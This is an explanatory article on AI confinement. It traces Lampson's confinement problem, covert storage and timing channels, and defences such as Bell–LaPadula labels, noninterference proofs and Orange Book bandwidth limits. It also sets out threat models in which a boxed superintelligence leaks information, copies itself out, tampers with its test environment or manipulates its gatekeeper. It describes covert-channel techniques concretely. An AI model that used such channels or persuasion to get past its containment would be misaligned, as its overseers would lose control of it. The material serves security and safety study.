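# AI confinement as a computer-security problem, from Lampson's confinement problem to leakproofing proposals

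## What does it mean to confine a machine more intelligent than its keepers?

AI confinement, also called AI boxing or AI containment, means running an artificial intelligence under restrictions that keep it from affecting the outside world except in ways its keepers allow. The subject grew out of two older ones. In computer security, Butler Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) how someone could run a stranger's program on private data without the program passing that data on. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers had also been speculating about machines that surpass human intelligence and go on to design better machines than people can. The combined question is whether people could run such a machine, watch it and benefit from it without it doing anything they have not agreed to. Most people who took up the question in the following decades thought this was not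 possible.

### Running a stranger's program

Nearly everyone runs programs they have no particular reason to trust, such as a free game, a tax calculator, or the code that arrives with a web page. A program is a set of stored instructions. Brown University's *Lecture 14*, a set of course notes on operating systems, calls a program a process while it is running. Many processes run on one machine at the same time and share its processor, memory and disk. The operating system is the software that divides up these resources and stops one process from interfering with another. OSTEP's *Introduction to Operating Systems*, a textbook chapter, gives "supervisor" as an early name for the operating system, and Lampson uses that word.

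Suppose the tax calculator comes from a company the user has never heard of. It might read her letters or delete her photographs. The standard remedy is to deny it access. One way to do this is to run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits a program's access to the rest of the system. According to the *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a sandboxed program usually cannot reach the file system or the network. A more drastic step is to run the program on a machine with no network connection.

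But the calculator needs her income figures to do its job, and access rules can't protect data that she hands over herself. She wants the program to use the figures without passing them to anyone else. Lampson called this the confinement problem: how to run a program so that it can't pass information to any program except its caller. In his terms, the customer is the caller who supplies the data, the service is the untrusted program, and the service's owner is the party to whom it might leak the data. He also noticed that a leak is harder for the customer to detect than a wrong answer, because it generally leaves her no evidence.

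A sandbox does not fully confine a program, because the program can send information through side effects that nobody intended as signals. If it alternates between using the processor heavily and leaving it idle, another program on the same machine will run slower and then faster, and the pattern can encode a message.

Computer scientists measure such leaks in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities a message can distinguish, so ten bits distinguish 1,024 cases and 33 bits about 8.6 billion, enough to single out any person now alive. A channel that carries one bit per second is far slower than a home internet connection, but in a day it moves 86,400 bits, or around 10,800 characters of plain text, which is several pages.

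Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that limiting how much information leaks does not limit the damage, since a sender capable of reasoning can use its few bits to leak whichever fact does the most harm. An ordinary program would select leaks this way only if someone had written it to do so.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The stranger's program in Lampson's note is no cleverer than its programmer, but the other half of the subject starts from a machine cleverer than any human. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better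 one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk, records that Good had sketched the mechanism in 1959 and that Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and take control.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." The philosopher David Chalmers brought the argument to an academic audience 45 years later, but his quotation of the passage stops just before that condition. Confinement becomes relevant if people can't count on the machine to be docile and need another way to control it.

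Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the labels that much of the later discussion uses. His "AI" is narrower than the everyday word and means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. With these he restated Good's argument in three premises:

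1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He kept the timescales loose on purpose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He measured intelligence only by behaviour, so he could leave aside whether the machine is conscious or truly understands anything. This is the right measure for confinement, because a keeper needs to know what the machine can do.

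The third premise depends on Good's reasoning, which requires that the improvements from one generation of machines to the next do not dwindle. If each generation gained half as much over its predecessor as the previous generation had gained, the total gain would never reach twice the first, even if the series ran forever. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which Chalmers noted and accepted for simplicity.

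Chalmers distinguished between machines becoming faster and machines becoming more intelligent. In what he called a speed explosion, machines of human ability design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop the process at some point. A speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. The distinction matters because some arguments about confinement concern a machine that only thinks very fast, while others concern one whose thoughts we could not follow at any speed.

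The labels also matter because confining an AI+ is a different task from confining an AI++, and Chalmers was far more hopeful about the earlier stages. The keepers cannot assume that a confined system will stay at the same level. Chalmers allowed that an intelligence explosion might run its course inside the confinement, although the host machine's computing power would limit it.

### What "getting out" can mean

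Writers on AI confinement use "getting out" for at least three different events, and a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

One way confinement can fail is that information leaks out, which is Lampson's only concern. The program itself doesn't have to escape. Once the information has leaked, the harm is done, even if the user deletes the program when it finishes its work.

Another risk is that the system gains unauthorized access to other machines or copies itself onto them. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) is about testing artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind. It warns that some goals would give such a system reasons to tamper with its test environment or to place copies of itself on the internet. Switching off the original machine would not stop those copies.

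A confined system can also act through people outside who do what it wants. Nothing then has to cross the boundary except the answers its keepers asked for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would be lethal, give an example in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, and everyone hopes that it will produce astonishing new technology through her. To build that technology, Alice will have to follow the AI's instructions and do many things she does not understand. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she in effect becomes the AI's arms and legs.

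The literature calls the person who reads a confined AI's output and could grant it more access the gatekeeper, and much of the argument concerns whether a gatekeeper can resist persuasion. Yudkowsky and Soares say their claim is broader than manipulation. Even if Alice is incorruptible and never gives the AI more access, she is still acting in the world on behalf of something whose plans she cannot check.

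All three events appear in the abstract of Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), who wrote guidelines for containment software. They wanted the software to guard against information leakage, cyberattacks and social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access).

The three can differ greatly. Over the same channel of one bit per second, copying out a one-gigabyte program, which is eight billion bits, would take more than 250 years, while sending a sentence of sixty characters would take eight minutes. A slow channel therefore seriously hinders a system from copying itself out but hardly hinders it from giving advice. If that advice persuades somebody to provide a faster channel, the system could copy itself out much sooner.

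### What goes in and what comes out

Lampson wanted to stop a program from leaking the data that a customer chose to give it. With a superintelligence, the system itself is the danger, and any information that reaches it may make it more capable. A system that knows nothing about people has little basis for working out how to influence them, but one with a library can learn a good deal about human psychology without talking to anyone. Chalmers therefore held that keepers must stop information from leaking in as well as out. He noted that they could never do so entirely, because the design of the system's surroundings already contains hints about the designers.

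A confined AI can have more channels to the outside world than are immediately apparent. An oracle AI, which only answers questions, has an obvious one in its answers. An AI that lives in a simulated world and speaks to nobody has one as soon as somebody looks at the simulation, because what the observer sees may change what the observer does.

An oracle needs at least one input channel to receive questions and one output channel to give answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concludes that such a system is strictly safer than an AI free to act, but still not particularly safe, because people can fall into traps or simply come to depend on its answers.

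### A short chronology

- 1965: Good describes the intelligence explosion and makes its benefits depend on a docile machine.
- 1973: Lampson states the confinement problem for ordinary programs.
- 1986: Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, a book on nanotechnology, proposes to confine advanced AI and use its results.
- 1993: The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replies that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".
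- 2002: Yudkowsky reports games in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.
- 2010: Chalmers describes the "leakproof singularity", the ideal of developing AI inside a virtual world from which nothing can leak, and rejects it as unattainable.
- 2012: The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), joins Lampson's problem to Chalmers's under the name AI Confinement Problem, in the year of a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* to which Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, counted 26 contributions.

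### Two claims about a perfect seal

Chalmers made two different kinds of claim when he wrote that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless."

The claim that no seal would hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave looks too strong if taken literally. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are as pessimistic as anyone about confinement, grant that one could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. The claim therefore has to be about systems that people watch or question. In that form, it is a prediction that a mind far beyond ours would manage to escape through any opening. Its defenders support it mostly by analogy and by general reflection on what great intelligence could achieve, and Chalmers hedged it with an "almost certainly".

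According to the claim of uselessness, a seal good enough to stop every effect on the world would stop the benefits too. This is close to true by definition for the machine under the concrete, which cures no diseases because it does nothing at all. The claim becomes debatable once the keepers allow a little to come out. A trustworthy yes or no is only one bit, but it can be very useful if the question is a good one. The case of the buried computer cannot settle whether any useful outputs are small enough, or easy enough to check, to be safe.

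Drexler's and Yampolskiy's proposals both belong in that middle ground. In his abstract, Yampolskiy proposes a protocol that "might delay" the harm from a superintelligence while people benefit from it, but he does not promise perfect confinement. A delay could be worth having even if both claims are true of perfect confinement.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a different objection, that nobody will try to confine such a machine. They call the old picture of an AI in a box "quaint" because companies now connect their systems to the internet and to their customers' email as fast as they can, since connected systems earn more. If this forecast about companies is right, confinement will fail because nobody attempts it, and it will remain unknown whether a determined keeper could have made it work.

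## What did Lampson show about confining a program?

Lampson's three-page note contains no theorems; he drew a handful of rules from a list of examples. He wrote it at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, when many people shared one large computer, an arrangement called time-sharing. In his conference slides *Perspectives on Security*, Lampson (2015) recalled that security had been easy before time-sharing, because users brought their data to the machine, controlled it while they were there and took everything away with them. Under time-sharing, each user still wanted a private machine, but users also wanted to share data and programs, and sharing programs gave rise to the confinement problem.

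### Why a leak is worse than a wrong answer

The service in Lampson's note may be proprietary, so the customer may not be able to read its code. He assumed that the system already enforces access rules well and that the service can reach only the data she grants it. The service can still harm her by doing its job badly or by leaking her data to its owner.

Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, which means checking beforehand that it does what its owner claims. But a customer who receives a wrong tax return can use it as evidence to demand her money back. A leak generally leaves her no evidence, and the prospect of complaints cannot deter a leak that nobody notices, so she needs a technical safeguard that works in advance.

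Lampson wanted a safeguard that would stop any program from leaking information. He did not promise that every program would still do its job under confinement, and he accepted that a misbehaving program might get stuck when it tried to leak. This standard is demanding because the rules cannot depend on what the service's code looks like or on how devious its author is.

Confining a program is also different from isolating it completely. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder defined confinement as giving a borrowed program access to data while making sure that it cannot release that data. They used a separate term, "complete isolation", for compartments between which no information or control can flow.

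### Seven ways to leak

Lampson numbered his possible leaks from 0 to 6, starting with the obvious ones.

0. The service remembers the data after the customer's call ends and hands them over the next time its owner calls it.
1. The service writes the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory, and he collects them whenever he likes.
2. The service creates a temporary file and gives its owner access. He checks for the file at intervals and reads it before the service finishes and the file disappears.
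3. The service sends a message to one of its owner's programs, using the system's ordinary facility for communication between processes.
4. The service encodes the data in the bill it issues for its work.
5. The service opens and closes a file that its owner can write to, and the owner's program detects whether the file is in use.
6. The service varies how it uses the machine, and another program running at the same time observes the effect on performance.

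A system can forbid the service outright from writing in its owner's directory or sending messages to his programs. Lampson thought it unreasonable to ban temporary files, because legitimate computations need them. The system therefore has to let the service create a temporary file without letting it control who else may read it.

Lampson credited the file lock and the effect on performance to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. These two examples make the problem hard because the service does nothing in either of them that looks like communication.

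### A message in the bill

The owner has to get a copy of the bill, so no access rule can keep it from him. Suppose an honest tax calculation costs $20.00, and the owner wants to know which of eight income brackets the customer falls into. The service charges her between $20.00 and $20.07, using the last digit to encode the bracket. She pays $20.05 without suspecting anything, and the owner learns three bits about her income.

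The size of the leak depends on how freely the service can set the price. If it may charge any amount from $20.00 to $29.99, it can choose among 1,000 different bills, so each bill can leak almost ten bits. Itemised bills with free text could carry far more. Lampson estimated that suitable restrictions on the form of the bill would cut the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits, but he thought eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

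This leak has a second version. If the owner pays the computer centre for the machine time his service uses, the service can waste a chosen amount of time to encode a message in the charge to his account. Lampson's remedy was to have the customer pay for the machine time.

### A message in a file lock

Suppose the service can read certain files that its owner can write, but cannot write anything itself. Many systems have an interlock that stops a program from reading a file while another program is changing it. The interlock also stops the owner's program from opening a file for writing while the service has it open for reading.

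This is enough to turn each file into a shared true-or-false variable, which is true while one of the programs has the file open and false while the file is closed. A program sets the variable to true by opening the file, retrying if the system refuses, and sets it to false by closing the file. The other program reads the variable by trying to open the file itself. The value is true if the system refuses and false if the attempt succeeds, in which case the reading program immediately closes the file again.

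A single variable is not quite enough for a message. The two programs run at speeds that neither controls, so the receiver might read the same bit twice or miss one, and two ones in a row would look just like a single long one. Lampson therefore used three files. One, called "data", holds the bit. The service uses "sendclock" to signal that a bit is ready, and the owner's program uses "receiveclock" to signal that it has taken the bit. Sending one bit then goes as follows:

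1. The service makes sure that the data file is open for a 1 or closed for a 0, and sets sendclock to true.
2. The owner's program waits until sendclock is true, tests the data file to get the bit, and sets receiveclock to true.
3. The service waits until receiveclock is true and sets sendclock back to false.
4. The owner's program waits until sendclock is false and sets receiveclock back to false.
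5. The service waits until receiveclock is false. Both clocks are now where they started, and it can send the next bit.

Neither program has written anything to the three files, and the service never exceeded its permission to read. The message passes through the supervisor, whose refusal to open a file is the signal.

This channel is not hard to close once someone has noticed it. When another program tries to write a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor can make a copy for the confined program to continue reading. The other program can then write to the file without any sign that it was in use. Hook (2007), in *Confinement*, a set of course slides, adds that the supervisor can delay copying until a conflict arises, which reduces overhead.

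### A message in the system's load

The last leak works through the speed of the shared machine and needs no files. A program can affect that speed by varying how much it uses the processor, how much it reads from disk, or how often it needs pages, the blocks of data that the system moves between disk and fast memory.

Such a channel is noisy, because many other things also affect the speed of a shared computer. Lampson pointed out that it can still carry messages despite the noise. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect channels, provides codes that get a message through reliably however small the service's effect on performance is, as long as it isn't zero. The simplest such code repeats each bit many times and lets the receiver take an average, which slows transmission. If the noise varies independently from one observation to the next, an effect one tenth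 as large takes about a hundred times as many observations to detect.

Lampson allowed that the resulting rate might be very low, but in practice it was not always low. On Multicians, a website about the time-sharing system Multics, someone recalls telling a colleague around 1976 that such channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later the colleague demonstrated two processes that passed typed phrases at teletype speed by causing page faults (requests for pages not currently in fast memory) and timing them.

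### Three classes of channel

Lampson sorted the channels in his examples into three classes. A storage channel uses anything stored by the supervisor that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, either immediately or later. Permanent files, temporary files and messages are clear examples. Lampson also included the file lock in this class. Neither program writes to the file, but the service changes the system's record of which files are in use when it opens the file.

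A legitimate channel is an output the service is meant to have, such as the bill. The service's answer to the customer is also legitimate, but it leaks nothing in Lampson's sense because she already has the data. With a confined AI, by contrast, the answer is one of the things its keepers worry about most.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for things that nobody meant to carry information, such as the service's effect on the system's load. Many later writers also count the file lock as covert, and Schroeder de Witt uses the bill to illustrate covert channels, although Lampson had classed it as legitimate.

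Lampson's grouping of channels makes most sense as a guide to remedies. The supervisor can deal with storage channels on its own, but Lampson thought the customer had to decide what information the bill and the system's load would carry.

### From total isolation to trusted programs

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must have no memory, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. This stops the service from storing a customer's data and handing it over when its owner calls. He thought the rule was easy to enforce on most systems of the time. It is inconvenient for the customer, who has to give a tax calculator last year's figures again every year.

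Lampson stated a rule that is sufficient for confinement, which he called total isolation. Under this rule, a confined program may not call any other program, and a call means anything the program does that passes control elsewhere. He immediately added that the rule is "quite impractical".

But the supervisor is also a program, and a service calls it whenever it opens a file. The file-lock example shows that even this harmless-looking request can leak data, so a totally isolated service could not use files. Even a service that makes no requests gives control to the supervisor when it needs a page from disk or when its turn on the processor ends, and in the load example the service leaks data through these events. To avoid them, the service would need a machine to itself, as in the days before time-sharing. Hook identifies resource sharing as the root problem and observes that the more efficiently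 hardware and operating systems share resources, the greater the risk of covert channels.

Lampson gets around this by treating confinement as a constraint that the system can impose on any program while it runs, rather than as a property of the program. If the tax calculator calls a sorting program, the system can confine the sorting program too, so that it cannot leak the figures for the calculator. If the system confines every program in the chain of calls, no information can leak.

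The chain must end, though, because the supervisor cannot itself be confined. Lampson proposed that the customer might trust the supervisor, meaning that she believes it will neither leak her data nor help a confined program leak it. Under the resulting rule, which he called transitivity, the system must also confine any program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts that program.

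Transitivity lets the service use files and call other programs again, but the customer then depends on the supervisor to block every remaining channel. Lampson thought the techniques for blocking storage channels were fairly straightforward, as with the copied file. The main difficulty is identifying every kind of storage the supervisor provides, including less obvious kinds such as the record of open files. He said no more about storage channels, but later work supported some of his optimism. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) reports that mathematical proofs rule out leaks through storage channels in seL4, an operating-system kernel, but do not cover leaks that depend on timing.

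### Masking and enforcement

Lampson proposed a single principle, called masking, for both legitimate and covert channels. A confined program must let its caller determine everything the program puts into them. Under this principle, the customer writes the bill for the service she is buying.

The owner of the service publishes his prices, and the customer, or an intermediary whom both sides trust, works out what she owes. The service no longer chooses the amount, so it cannot hide a message in the bill. Lampson admitted that this seems absurd at first sight, but companies already buy goods in much the same way, by sending a purchase order that states the price, which the seller can refuse.

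The bill may still reveal something. If the published price is ten cents a page, the service's owner learns how many pages the customer submitted. However, the customer can see this before she agrees, and the service cannot make the bill reveal more. Lampson did not discuss it, but a refusal could also leak one bit if the service could refuse the job after reading the customer's data and its owner learned of the refusal.

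Masking the system's load is harder, because the customer can write a bill but cannot control how a program uses the processor and the disk. Lampson therefore added a rule he called enforcement, under which the supervisor makes the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified. The supervisor slows the program down if it would run too fast and generates spurious disk requests if it reads too little. An observer on the same machine then sees the specified pattern whatever data the program is handling.

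Lampson called this conceptually straightforward but warned that it may take a lot of resources. If nine runs in ten need one minute and the tenth needs ten minutes, depending on the data, the supervisor has to make every run last ten minutes to hide the difference. This raises the average from 1.9 minutes to ten. The spurious disk requests also take up capacity that other people's programs could use. Two years later Lipner, in a comment on the note that Hook quotes, wrote that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty."

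Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage. The supervisor can limit the covert channels to a known maximum rate. If the limit is one bit every ten seconds, a service that runs for a minute can leak at most six bits through them, while one that runs all day can leak 8,640. Lampson did not suggest an acceptable rate, and no single rate would suit everyone, because even a few bits can do great harm, depending on what they reveal.

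### Can anyone build a trustworthy supervisor?

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. But he argued that a trustworthy supervisor is possible. He wrote that the number of channels is surprisingly large but certainly not infinite, so designers can list them and block them one by one.

These two positions are compatible because Lampson offered only what he called a plausibility argument. For that argument he treated his examples as a complete list, though he made clear that they covered only the possibilities he had been able to think of. If the list is complete, the rules are enough. But designers who have no rigorous way to find every channel cannot show that their list is complete, so they might build a supervisor that leaks nothing and still be unable to prove it to a customer.

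Schroeder de Witt stresses Lampson's pessimism, writing that he suspected guaranteed confinement may be routinely impossible in even moderately complicated systems. This is a fair reading of Lampson's view of guarantees, but he did not say that the leaks themselves are unavoidable. Schroeder de Witt also says that designers settle for a slower leak, by reducing a channel's capacity, when they cannot remove the channel. Lampson recommended this to save money, even where the supervisor could enforce full masking.

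In his 2015 slides, Lampson summed up the problem of covert channels in the phrase "Abstractions don't keep secrets", citing his own work from 1972. An abstract description of a program gives its inputs and outputs but leaves out its running time, its power use and the radiation its hardware emits, all of which someone nearby may be able to measure. Lampson also wrote that people know how to secure something simple very well, but not how to secure something complex.

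## How far did computer security get in closing covert channels?

Lampson left open how to find every channel in a real system, and how to hide a program's effect on the shared machine without wasting most of its capacity. The US military paid for much of the research that followed because it wanted to process secret and unclassified material on the same computers. Researchers soon regrouped Lampson's three classes of channel. They extended "covert channel" to include storage channels, and used "timing channel" for any channel in which one program signals to another by changing how long something takes for it.

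### Labels for everything a program can write

Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) argued that an operating system could enforce much of confinement through a formally stated access policy. The military already had such a policy for paper documents, which gave each document a level, such as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and each person a clearance. The Bell–LaPadula model applies these rules to computers. A program may not read anything above its own level or write to anything below it.

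The ban on writing downwards, known as the star-property, is needed because a program may not be trustworthy even when its user is. A general can be trusted to write an unclassified memo, but the general's program might copy secrets into it. Suppose the system labels a customer's income figures secret, and the owner of the tax calculator she uses has no clearance. The calculator must run at the secret level to read the figures, so the system prevents it from writing anything the owner can read. This blocks Lampson's leaks through permanent files, temporary files and messages, whatever the calculator's code does.

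However, the rule protects only labelled objects. The record of which files are open needs a label too, or the file lock still leaks information. Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of course slides that summarises Lipner's paper, says identifying every such object is difficult but possible.

Lipner himself overlooked a covert channel in the "high water mark" rule, which he offered as an alternative to the star-property. Under this rule, a new file takes the level of the most highly classified thing its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, replied that if programs at lower levels can detect that a file exists, a confined program can send ten bits by choosing how many files to create, from none to 1,023. He wrote that the star-property appeared to prevent this, and suggested renaming it the "confinement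 property".

Even a mathematical proof could leave the same kind of oversight in place. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Millen recalled proving that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. The kernel's designer then told him that a secret program could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model did not treat the remaining quota as something a program could write.

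### A private clock for each program

Labels do little against timing channels, because a program doesn't need permission to detect that it is running slowly. According to University of Texas slides on Lipner's paper, a program can roughly estimate the time by reading a clock or counting the instructions it has executed.

Lipner's remedy was virtual time, in which each program is given a clock that depends only on its own activity. A calculation that takes the owner's program one second on an idle machine takes two seconds of real time if the tax calculator is using half the processor, but the virtual clock still shows one. The owner's program then cannot tell whether the tax calculator was busy.

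*The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013), a review written forty years after Lampson's note, repeats Lipner's warning that users still perceive real time outside the system. If the result reaches the owner's screen after two seconds instead of one, he learns what the virtual clock was meant to hide.

To prevent that, the system must also keep real running times independent of what other programs do. According to Multicians, the scheduler would have to reserve processor time slots for the higher levels in advance, and leave the processor idle when those levels don't need their slots. If secret jobs are assigned half the slots and use a tenth of those, 45 per cent of the processor's time is wasted, even when unclassified jobs are waiting. Similar waste would arise with the disk and the memory. This explains why Lipner thought storage channels could be closed with little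 overhead and the remaining channel could not. Purdue's slides report his conclusion that closing it is very difficult at a minimum, and perhaps impossible where programs share physical resources.

### Searching with a matrix

Neither labels nor virtual clocks help with a channel that nobody has noticed. In 1982, Richard Kemmerer presented the shared resource matrix, a systematic way to search for channels. Each row is a shared resource or a property of one, and each column is a basic operation. An R in a cell means the operation reveals something about that resource or property, and an M means the operation can modify it.

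Here is a small matrix for an invented system. To keep it simple, writing only replaces existing contents and takes no extra space.

| Shared property | Open a file | Read a file | Write a file | Create a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the file | | R | M | |
| Whether the file is in use | R, M | | | |
| Free disk space | | | | R, M |

Opening a file has both letters in the second row because it succeeds only if the file is free, and it then puts the file in use. Creating a file has both letters in the third row because it fails when the disk is full and takes up space when it succeeds.

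A row with both an R and an M indicates a possible channel. The analyst then checks whether a confined program may perform an operation marked M while an unconfined program may perform one marked R.

- **Contents:** The two Bell–LaPadula rules already block this row. The owner's program may not read a secret file, and the star-property stops the service from writing to an unclassified one.
- **File in use:** The service may open an unclassified file in order to read it, and the owner's program can find out by trying to open it too. This is Lampson's file lock.
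- **Free space:** The service may fill the disk with secret files, and the owner's program will then fail to create one of its own. This works in the same way as the quota channel that surprised Millen.

An analyst could find both leaks here without having thought of either trick. For a timing channel, the analyst also checks that the two programs share a time reference and that the sender can vary the property at will.

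Crowell and colleagues say that the matrix method gives better assurance but no guarantee that the analyst has found everything. If a property is left out of the rows, the analysis does not cover it. Millen reported that people still preferred the matrix to automatic flow-analysis tools. Those tools needed a formal specification of the system, which programmers disliked writing, whereas an analyst could fill in a matrix from little more than a summary of the commands. The tools also reported channels that did not exist.

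Some covert channels fit neither of the standard kinds, storage and timing. A disk's arm stays where the last request left it, and another program may be able to infer the arm's position from how long its own request takes or from the order in which the disk serves several requests. Millen joked that this was either a timing channel with a storage exploitation or a storage channel with a timing exploitation.

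### A definition of no leak at all

The matrix lists possible channels but doesn't define what it would mean for a system to have none. Goguen and Meseguer supplied a definition, which they called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

In symbols, let *w* be any sequence of commands, each recorded with the user who gave it. Let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the system has carried out *w*. Let purge(*w*, *G*) be the same sequence with every command by members of group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with group *H* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

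out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge(*w*, *G*), *u*).

The notation here is simpler than the original, and the name "purge" comes from Rushby's later restatement in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992).

Suppose a disk has room for three files. The service creates three, and when the owner's program tries to create one, the system replies "disk full". If the service's commands are deleted, the same request succeeds. The outputs differ, so the service interferes with the owner. Giving each a fixed share of the disk closes this channel, because the owner then gets the same reply in both cases.

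The definition covers every possible sequence of commands, of which there are infinitely many, so testing can't establish it. Goguen and Meseguer later found a way to prove it by checking single steps, with a result called the unwinding theorem. In Rushby's version, the designer first decides which states of the system look alike to each user, and then proves three things:

1. If two states look alike to a user, any command by that user gives the same output in both.
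2. If two states look alike to a user and the system carries out the same command in both, the results still look alike to that user.
3. A command by someone who must not interfere with a user leaves the state looking the same to that user.

To see why this is enough, suppose two copies of the system start in the same state, and one carries out the full sequence while the other carries out the purged one. Condition 2 keeps the copies looking alike to the user whenever both carry out a command, and condition 3 does so whenever only the first copy does. At the end, condition 1 guarantees that the user gets the same output from both.

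Noninterference rules out some storage channels that the Bell–LaPadula model leaves open, because it restricts everything a user can see and not just access to labelled objects. But it covers only the outputs included in the mathematical model of the system. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users can presumably get information in ways outside the system, and did not try to describe those ways. If the model omits running time, a system can satisfy the definition and still leak information through its timing.

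The definition can also be too strict. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, another set of slides, gives the example of a system that scrambles a secret message with a string of random bits and sends the result to an unclassified user. The result reveals nothing about the message to a user who doesn't have the random string. But deleting the message changes the bits the system sends, so the system fails the test.

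Encryption devices therefore need an exception. Rushby, building on work by Haigh and Young, adapted noninterference to policies that let information leave a protected area only through a named intermediary, such as an encryption unit. He pointed out that specifying what the intermediary must do is a separate problem. A proof that a system follows such a policy could show that all of a confined AI's output passes through its gatekeeper, but not that the gatekeeper will make good decisions about it.

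### How many bits per second did the Pentagon accept?

To give government buyers a standard that manufacturers could meet, the US Department of Defense (1985) issued the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. It sorted systems into seven classes, which from lowest to highest were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Developers had to look for covert channels only in systems at class B2 or above. At B2 they had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels, at B3 they had to search for all kinds of covert channel, and at A1 they also had to use formal methods of analysis. For each channel they found, they had to measure or estimate its maximum bandwidth, meaning its capacity in bits per second.

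The Orange Book did not ask developers to remove every channel they found. Its guideline on covert channels explains that many techniques for slowing a channel also slow down legitimate users, so designers must trade one against the other. It gives three figures:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's bandwidth is high. The reason given is that many computer terminals ran at about this rate, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device could print.
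- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 1 bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to audit use of the channel wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and deal with it.

These limits prevent large leaks much better than small ones. A small leak can still be serious, because a modern encryption key is often only 256 bits long and anyone who has the key can read whatever it protects.

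| Rate of leak | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Plain text leaked in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.56 seconds | about 1,080,000 characters |
| 1 bit per second | 256 seconds, or just over 4 minutes | about 10,800 characters |
| 0.1 bits per second | 2,560 seconds, or about 43 minutes | about 1,080 characters |

A channel at half the audit threshold would still leak the key in under an hour and a half. The guideline compared a channel's speed with a terminal's, so it did not account for the damage a short message can do.

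Capacity can also mislead because it measures the rate a channel can sustain over the long run. Suppose the first bit takes one second to send, the second takes two, the third takes three, and so on. The average rate falls towards zero, so the channel's capacity is zero, yet it delivers all 256 bits of a key in 32,896 seconds, or about nine hours. A limit on the total number of bits that may ever leave would prevent this leak, but a limit on capacity would not.

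### What practitioners concluded by 1999

Millen insisted that the thresholds were only guidelines, and that officials kept expanding and revising them. By the time he wrote, the upper threshold was also no longer meaningful, because programs competing for the same internal wiring of a computer could signal at thousands of bits per second. He called such hardware channels "nearly unavoidable". At the low end of the scale, he asked how long a 512-bit key would stay secret if it leaked at one bit per second, which works out to about eight and a half minutes.

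The countermeasures he described mostly slow a channel down or add noise to it. "Fuzzy time" makes the system's clock randomly inaccurate, so a receiver can't time events precisely. The Data Pump, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, passes messages from a low security level to a high one. The high side must acknowledge each message, and the timing of the acknowledgements could carry information back down, so the pump adds random delays to them.

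One simple remedy is to add a fixed delay to every request a program makes to the operating system. If a covert channel needs one request per bit, a delay of ten milliseconds keeps it below 100 bits per second. The same delay adds ten seconds to the running time of a legitimate program that makes a thousand requests. Administrators can slow the channel as much as they like, provided their users will accept the longer waits.

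Researchers proposed avoiding covert channels altogether. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* considers when an organisation can tolerate them and concludes that many would want systems without any. It says that suitable designs would differ radically from the prototypes of the time. Millen recalled that Proctor and Neumann had proposed a shared disk server with no covert channels, but nobody built it. He suggested, not quite seriously, that sponsors preferred to keep believing such a system was impossible.

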